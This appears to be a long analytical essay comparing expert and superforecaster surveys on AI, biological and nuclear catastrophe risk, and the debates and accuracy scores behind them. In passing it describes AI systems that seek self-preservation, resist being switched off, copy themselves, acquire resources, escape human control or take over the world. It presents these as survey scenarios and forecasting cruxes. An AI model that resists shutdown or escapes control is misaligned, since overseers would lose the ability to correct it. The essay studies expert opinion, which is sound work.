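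The answer format is a more plausible explanation for the difference between the medians. Bensinger let people write any number. Clarke and colleagues offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may also sound more likely than Clarke and colleagues' "existential catastrophe". The two surveys' respondents may have differed as well, but wording and format seem likely to have moved the median, even among people who think about these probabilities professionally.

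Clarke and colleagues were mainly interested in how a catastrophe would happen. They asked respondents to assume that one had occurred and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world;
- many AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail catastrophically;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
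- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic;
- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. Individual estimates varied far more than the medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. If specialists' concern came from one strong argument that outsiders hadn't heard, one would expect them to agree more about what will go wrong. But several different arguments could each have persuaded some specialists.

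Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and their figures are now of mainly historical interest. More recent studies covered other questions. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend, on subjects from demographics to personality traits. They generally did not expect AGI within five years. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used 17 semi-structured interviews to find out which beliefs about strategy are consensus, contested or fringe, because many ideas in the field never get written down. The summit's organisers returned to probabilities in 2026, but they asked a new question of a different list of people, so the closeness of their 25% to Bensinger's 30% doesn't show that specialists' views have stayed the same.

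### Familiarity with safety concepts

Severin Field gave AI safety specialists and other AI researchers the same questionnaire for the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed about 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, through which Field ran the study. Most of the specialists came from the fellowship.

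Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The published results contain no probabilities of catastrophe, so they can't be compared with the other surveys' medians. The ratings fell into two clusters. People who agreed that future AI systems will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

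Field calls these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The beliefs within each worldview were correlated, but the data don't show that people divide neatly into two camps. A correlation of 0.25 was enough to link two statements, and many respondents may be somewhere in the middle. The groups agreed on some points. Across the whole sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought people overstate them.

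Many respondents knew little about the ideas behind concern over AI risk. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more tended to be more worried. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The most concerned respondents, though, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

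The specialists may account for much of this pattern. They made up about 9% of respondents, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. Their average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. They also presumably knew the safety terms far better than the other respondents did.

In Field's survey, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. If the specialists' familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above everybody else's, which is a guess, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Most of the correlation could therefore mean that safety researchers know safety terms and worry about safety. The much larger ESPAI sample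 is better evidence that the link also exists among ordinary machine learning researchers.

### Whether concern or expertise comes first

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, specialists give high figures because they have studied the subject, and other researchers would probably raise their estimates if they studied it too. Another explanation is that people who already worry about AI go into AI safety. In that case, the specialists' high figures reflect who enters the field and add little evidence about the risk itself.

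A survey taken at one moment can't show whether safety specialists were already worried about AI when they entered the field or became worried by studying it. If 100 out of 1,000 young AI researchers become safety specialists, it could be that worried people were much more likely to join and nobody's opinion ever changed. It could also be that everyone was equally likely to join and some became more worried as they studied the subject.

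| | Worried people join | Study causes worry |
|---|---|---|
| Worried at the start | 255 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Worried people who join | 75 | 20 |
| Unworried people who join | 25 | 80 |
| Joiners who become worried | 0 | 55 |
| Worried specialists in the survey | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Worried non-specialists in the survey | 180 of 900 | 180 of 900 |

A survey would record only the last two rows, and they are identical. A larger sample or a perfect response rate wouldn't help. Asking how much people know about AI safety wouldn't help either, because worried people probably read more about it.

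People leaving the field could produce the same result. Someone who studies the arguments and finds them weak will probably leave to work on something else, and so won't be included in the next survey. The remaining specialists would be worried even if only a minority of the people who studied the arguments found them convincing.

There is little evidence about how specialists' views change over time, and it is mixed. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they now gave a lower probability to the scenario of a single hostile superintelligence than in their first year in the field. They may have moved that probability to other scenarios rather than become less concerned overall. One of Bensinger's respondents, who worked at OpenAI and had been in the field for about six years, said their estimates had barely changed in two years. People's memories of what they used to believe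 are also unreliable.

Field's study was the only one of these that directly tested the effect of reading. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the texts had any effect.

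Randomisation makes this the right kind of test, because the readers didn't choose their text. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Field also told participants that the reading would take less than five minutes, which is hardly comparable to years of work on the subject. The result is evidence against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the basic argument, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect.

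To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they enter the field. They could start with training programmes such as MATS, which had more than 700 applicants over two rounds in 2024 and 2025. Organisers could ask all applicants for a probability when they apply and again two years later, including those who have left AI safety. If worried people are more likely to enter the field, applicants' first figures should already be close to the specialists'. If studying AI safety raises people's estimates, their figures should start near other researchers' and then rise.

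Applicants are already interested in AI safety, so a rise might have happened without the programme. If a programme has several equally good candidates for its last places, it could choose among them by lottery, and any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the programme. The losers might study the subject on their own, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

A lottery would still provide little evidence about people who would never apply. To study them, researchers could pay a random selection of machine learning researchers to spend several weeks reading the safety literature, and compare them with colleagues who spent the time on something else. The "concerned" participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate study couldn't serve as such a group because they held their views before the study began. The reading list would need to include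 the best sceptical writing as well as the best warnings, because reading only warnings might well raise people's estimates whether or not the warnings were right.

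## Panels of biosecurity, nuclear and national security experts

People who work on AI safety may have entered the field because they already feared AI, which makes their high estimates hard to interpret. Most biologists, arms control specialists and defence officials chose their careers for other reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed biosecurity and nuclear specialists alongside superforecasters, so readers can check whether experts in older fields also give higher estimates than generalists. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals but no generalists.

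### Language models and epidemics

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology labs, members of a consortium for engineering biology, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Of the 46, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory work, 11 only in biosecurity and eight only in laboratory work. The workshop attendees probably already thought AI mattered to biosecurity, but the faculty were not selected for that view.

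*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number of invitations at about 1,500, which makes the response rate 3%, a fifth of ESPAI's in 2023. The invitation listed the expected workload as 5 to 15 hours. That would put off busy people whatever they believed, but a biologist who found AI-assisted bioweapons far-fetched would have had even less reason to take part.

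The experts estimated the risk in 2028 with no assumption about AI, then under 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some capability. The table gives the median expert's answers for two of these scenarios, and for one of them with safeguards added.

| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
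| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

With the safeguards in place, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the models' safety rules, and the law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. Nobody can score that forecast unless both the capability and the safeguards come about.

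In its summary, the institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no figures. With groups of 22 and 46 people, results described as similar could easily differ by a factor of two.

Both groups underestimated how soon models would reach these capabilities. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the forecasts.

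The median expert's 1.5% estimate may not apply today, even though its condition has been met. An expert who expected AI to pass the test only in the 2030s may have been imagining AI that was also far more capable in every other way. If AI passed early because the test was easier than it looked, the 1.5% assumed more capable AI than exists now. Later evidence from a different set of forecasters suggests that they took this view. When the institute asked a new panel about 2028, after o3's result, the median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths.

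### Novices in the laboratory

That panel's main task was to predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists expected before they knew the results. The table shows the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

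| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Every group expected language models to help, but the experiment found no significant effect. Virologists, who know the most about this kind of work, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how much practice the techniques once took them. The groups were small, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, the superforecasters ranked lowest and the virologists highest more than three-quarters of the time.

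In this experiment, the specialists did worse than the generalists on almost exactly the kind of question that a commenter on the forum post had suggested asking virologists. The commenter recommended asking them specific questions, such as whether first-timers can carry out key laboratory techniques, instead of asking how much they fear a pandemic. That is sensible advice, because the answers to specific questions can be checked.

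Biologists in the earlier study underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, whereas these forecasters overestimated its usefulness in lab work. The results don't show that specialists generally overestimate or underestimate what AI can do.

The 15 people who forecast the experiment most accurately (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists) gave only a slightly lower estimate of the danger than the full panel of 77. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the panel. A quarter of the panel gave estimates of 0.005% or below and another quarter gave 1% or above, at least a 200-fold difference.

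Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the annual risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate was 0.7%.

### Nuclear war

The institute also worked with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, to survey 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear war. According to the network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. A later article based on the survey, summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, defines the catastrophe as a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million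 people.

The fivefold gap is close to those in the XPT, where specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and eight times for AI. The XPT's nuclear gap could have arisen because it had only about a dozen nuclear specialists or because it asked about an event as extreme as extinction. That is less likely now that a much larger group has shown a similar gap on a question about a smaller catastrophe with a nearer deadline.

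One possible reason is that specialists can think of more ways for a war to start. The experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. If each of the five has a 1% chance, the total is almost 5%. Someone who thought mainly about Russia and NATO would estimate about 1%. This is only a guess about how people reached their answers, but it could also apply to AI, since AI safety specialists work on identifying ways AI could go wrong.

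The experts' figure works out to about 0.25% per year, close to the biosecurity panel's 0.3%. But the nuclear event would kill at least 100 times as many people, so similar annual figures do not mean the two groups consider their dangers equally serious.

### National security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who work on American national security. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

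The organisers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Almost a third of those invited took part, ten times the rate in the biosecurity study, perhaps because participants received $150 for a questionnaire that took less than an hour. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, senior diplomats and former National Security Council staff.

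They were also unusually involved with AI. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current job. The most common area of expertise was technology or technology policy (55%), well ahead of defence (35%) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (15%). National security professionals who rarely think about AI might answer quite differently. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. In the report's foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general say the sample size was meant to keep the audience from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample can't correct for bias in who was invited.

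The median respondent expected AGI in 2032, 18 years earlier than LEAP's experts did in the same spring (2050) and a year earlier than the AI safety leaders (2033). The median respondent was 90% sure of AGI by 2040. The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, with no test for this and no limit on cost. LEAP's definition was stricter and capped the cost. The looser definition and the different sample would both be expected to produce earlier dates, and the two surveys cannot be used to separate their effects.

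The median date for the move from AGI to superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond humans in all domains, was 2038. Twenty respondents said it would never happen. Some commented that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for making policy, or that companies defined them to attract investment.

Respondents then estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the report says instead that 33% of respondents expected such a loss of control, which is a different claim, and adds that humans would have "no way to regain it". The answers might be so far apart because respondents had different events in mind. Someone thinking of an AI agent that escapes for a weekend could reasonably answer 90%, while someone thinking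 of a permanent loss could answer 5%.

Whatever they had in mind, most respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years at less than 1%. So the 33% is not comparable with the 10% median on ESPAI's question, which asked about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by losing control of AI.

### Why the 61% is not a probability

The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Respondents chose one range for how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and another for how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. The researchers then compared the two ranges.

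Only 56 of the 111 respondents chose a range for both the risk and their limit for acceptable risk. Of these, 25 placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61% figure combines the 25 and the nine, but the nine are ambiguous, because a person who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% could choose the same range twice. Only the 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly believe the risk already exceeds their own limit, although the report states at one point that most of the experts do.

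The 61% result depends on people's tolerance for risk as much as on their estimates, so it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Suppose one respondent thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and would accept at most 0.5%, while another thinks it is 15% and would accept 25%. Only the first counts towards the 61%, although the second thinks a catastrophe is more than seven times as likely. A group with a typical estimate of 2% could produce the same result as a group with a typical estimate of 30%.

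Respondents' tolerance for risk may have determined most of this survey's result. The most common limit, chosen by 35% of respondents, was below 1%, and another 24% said they were too uncertain to name one. About 46% of those who named a limit therefore chose this range. If it was the lowest range on offer, everyone who chose it counted as being at or above their limit, even if they thought a catastrophe was almost impossible, because they could not have placed the risk in a lower range. If the 56 had similar limits, this would account for about three-quarters of the 61%.

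The risk question on its own is more informative. About 40% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 5% chance, and 26% gave it at least 10%. But many people who named a limit evidently didn't choose a range for the risk. If the percentages count them in the total, the share giving at least 5% would be higher among people who gave an estimate, possibly above half. The published figures therefore don't show whether the median estimate is above or below 5%.

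### Specialists and generalists

Nuclear specialists rated the risk of nuclear war higher than superforecasters did, and biorisk experts did the same for most of the biological risks in the XPT. The exception was a catastrophe from natural pathogens, for which Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biorisk experts. In the 2025 biosecurity study, the two groups again gave similar answers.

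The groups seem to agree more when they can count past events. Natural pandemics have a long history, so forecasters can start from how often they have killed a given share of humanity. No such record exists for extinction or for a war that uses hundreds of nuclear weapons, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment of what is plausible. The 2025 question also concerned a single year in the near future and a much smaller death toll than the XPT's.

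Recruitment could also explain the pattern. The XPT drew many of its specialists from circles concerned with existential risk, and according to the forum post, 12 of its 80 experts were graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. The 2025 study approached laboratory faculty and professional bodies. The XPT's biorisk experts agreed with the superforecasters about natural pathogens, but recruitment could still explain the pattern because the circles they came from worry specifically about engineered pandemics.

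Few of these numbers can be compared with the extinction figures from other surveys. The 0.3% is the risk for one year. If it stayed at that level, the chance of at least one such epidemic by 2100 would be about 20%, but an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave almost everyone alive. A nuclear war that killed 10 million would also be far short of extinction. Each estimate is an upper limit on the forecasters' probability of extinction from that cause, since extinction by nuclear war can't be more likely than a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, but the limit is too high to be useful.

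The national security professionals' answer of less than 1% within 50 years is the only figure here that is directly about extinction from AI. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% by 2100, a deadline about 24 years later. The answer format may explain part of the difference, because a list of ranges that includes "below 1%" makes a small answer look normal. A range also can't distinguish 0.9% from one in a million. Even so, the national security professionals expected AGI by 2032 and gave a one-in-three chance of AI escaping human control within a decade, but most considered extinction very unlikely.

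## What debates and accuracy scores show about the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people with opposing views of AI risk to debate each other, first in the XPT and then in a smaller study in 2023. It has also begun scoring the XPT's superforecasters and experts on questions whose answers are now known.

### Four months of paid argument

The XPT awarded prizes for written arguments to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful, which gave participants a financial reason to be persuasive. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, gives the medians from before and after the debates. When participants forecast alone, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the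 superforecasters. After the debates, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. But the superforecasters had also lowered their estimate, moving further from the experts, whose figure was still eight times theirs. The gap in log odds closed by only about a sixth. Karger gave little weight even to that change. The participants had been talking to one another, so the usual significance test overstates the evidence, and news about AI safety may have reassured the experts more than any argument did.

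One observer who followed the debates as they happened sometimes saw participants change their forecasts when a teammate pointed out a fact they had overlooked. At other times, an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and the discussion made no further progress.

In a 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs methodically as evidence comes in. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result could prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and expected other people's long-range AI forecasts to be higher than they were.

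Both observations have more innocent explanations. Someone who believes that AI progress is exponential should give ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100, whether or not anyone will check. People also overestimate how many others agree with them when they mostly talk to people who do. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant topic, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI advances were hype, and so was unprepared to argue with them. But this explanation mainly applies to the worried side, and the superforecasters didn't change their minds either.

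Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered the simpler theory that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. If he was right, more time and better advocates should have produced more agreement.

### Twenty-two people chosen to disagree

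The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and identify the evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two groups of 11. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasoning well. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first members of this group, and the organisers then searched more widely in the effective altruism community.

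Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century could be decisive, and questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group.

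All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
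| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave the same reason, which was that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one credited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A tenth also raised theirs, but only to correct a typing error.)

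These medians don't show how common either view is. Someone who gave 3%, the median among the XPT's AI experts, would have fitted neither group. The 250-fold gap at the start therefore comes from the recruitment rule. The organisers could have filled both groups if 60% of AI researchers gave less than 1% and 5% gave more than 10%, or if 5% gave less than 1% and 60% gave more than 10%. Averaging the two groups doesn't help, because the result depends on how many people are in each. The final mean across all 22 people is about 12%, but it would have been about 8% with 15 sceptics and seven concerned participants of the same kinds.

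Choosing people this way also limits what the study can show about persuasion. The organisers wanted people who could defend a strong view well, and such people are probably the hardest to persuade. Someone with an estimate of around 3% might have changed their mind after ten hours.

### Understanding without agreement

The researchers had four hypotheses about why the two sides disagreed. One, roughly Alexander's, was that the participants hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. At the end of the project, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is very hard and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought it was technically hard to make AI systems do what people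 intend, and that companies had incentives to cut corners.

The two sides used the same form of argument to reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and one concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the hypothesis, which seems fair. A person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the sceptics did two and a half times as much work as their opponents. Karger said in the interview that critics can always ask for more hours, and that he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

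### What 2030 could settle

Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should agree much more after the next few years. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change somebody's estimate. They chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

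One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the pair of participants for whom this question had its median effect, the sceptic initially put the risk at 0.2% and would stay within a few hundredths of a percentage point of that whatever METR found. The concerned participant initially put it at 22.9% and would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if not. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. The pair together gave the finding a 22% chance, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point from nearly 23, or 5%.

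Most of that shrinkage comes from the case in which nothing alarming is found and the concerned participant becomes less worried. An alarming finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will be above 1% by 2030, because that chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%. Very confident people never expect to change their minds much, so the small expected effect of the cruxes doesn't mean that events couldn't surprise them.

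Some popular topics hardly mattered to either side. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged more than 4% up to 2030, or if governments required tests of AI models before release. The groups also gave similar probabilities that AI would pass the study's coding milestone by 2030, with medians of 65% for the concerned group and 70% for the sceptics.

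The most informative crux for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their views. For the concerned group, this was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimate in either case, so learning the answer would, on average, push the groups further apart. For the median sceptic, the most informative crux was whether superforecasters would change their views.

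News that persuades someone whose judgement you trust is probably important, so it is reasonable to give it weight. But a person's estimate then depends partly on whom they listen to, and a survey that recruits through one network will pick up many people who listen to the same few experts.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants.

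Karger takes this to mean that the groups disagree strongly about when AI will be dangerous and less about whether it will be. That is only partly convincing, because the long-range question covered a broader set of outcomes as well as having a later deadline. Besides extinction, it included the loss of half the world's population because AI systems had the wrong goals, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

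The groups had already been close on one of these less extreme outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause wellbeing to collapse by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group. The median chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% in the concerned group. Much of the sceptics' 30% may therefore be for futures in which humanity survives but wellbeing collapses.

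However, asking about a different outcome does not always bring the groups' estimates closer. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The two groups' dates differed most on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Since most sceptics expected very capable AI before 2100, they must have thought it would take centuries for AI to go from outperforming people to displacing them. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans.

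A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the project questioned what the dates measured. The wording doesn't make clear whether humans would count as displaced if they followed the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into artificial minds, so two people who expect the same future could give dates centuries apart.

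The last hypothesis was that the disagreement comes from worldviews that have little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. This would help explain why XPT participants who gave high figures for AI risk also gave high figures for nuclear and biological risks. The evidence is weaker than for the other hypotheses because it rests on the researchers' reading of the discussions. The researchers also noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question. They wondered whether personality played a part, but did not test for it.

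### Scores on settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-range questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about as far as the bottom 3% of a class is from the middle.

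The typical individual in either group failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

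The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
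| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

These results should raise trust in the experts somewhat, but they are not decisive. All four went the same way because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are better treated as a single result. For someone who began with equal confidence in both groups' picture of AI progress, that gives odds of roughly 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favor. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but only if the four results were independent.

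The climate questions are another reason for caution. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. That made them more accurate about AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate about green technology, which didn't. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

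The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-range accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

The test could hardly have found a link between short-range skill and judgements about extinction, even if one exists. Karger had earlier compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-range forecasts barely differed. People who make nearly the same forecasts get nearly the same scores, whoever is right about 2100. He compared the problem to looking at the start of a curve, when nobody can yet tell whether it is flat or exponential.

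### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

The newer panel has underestimated AI too. In late 2025, LEAP asked its panelists to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

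One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but three between them. By that measure, the state of the art had gone from three problems to five, a smaller gain than from one to five. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for this question, only that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. When experts and superforecasters disagreed in this survey, the experts usually expected more progress, as in earlier surveys.

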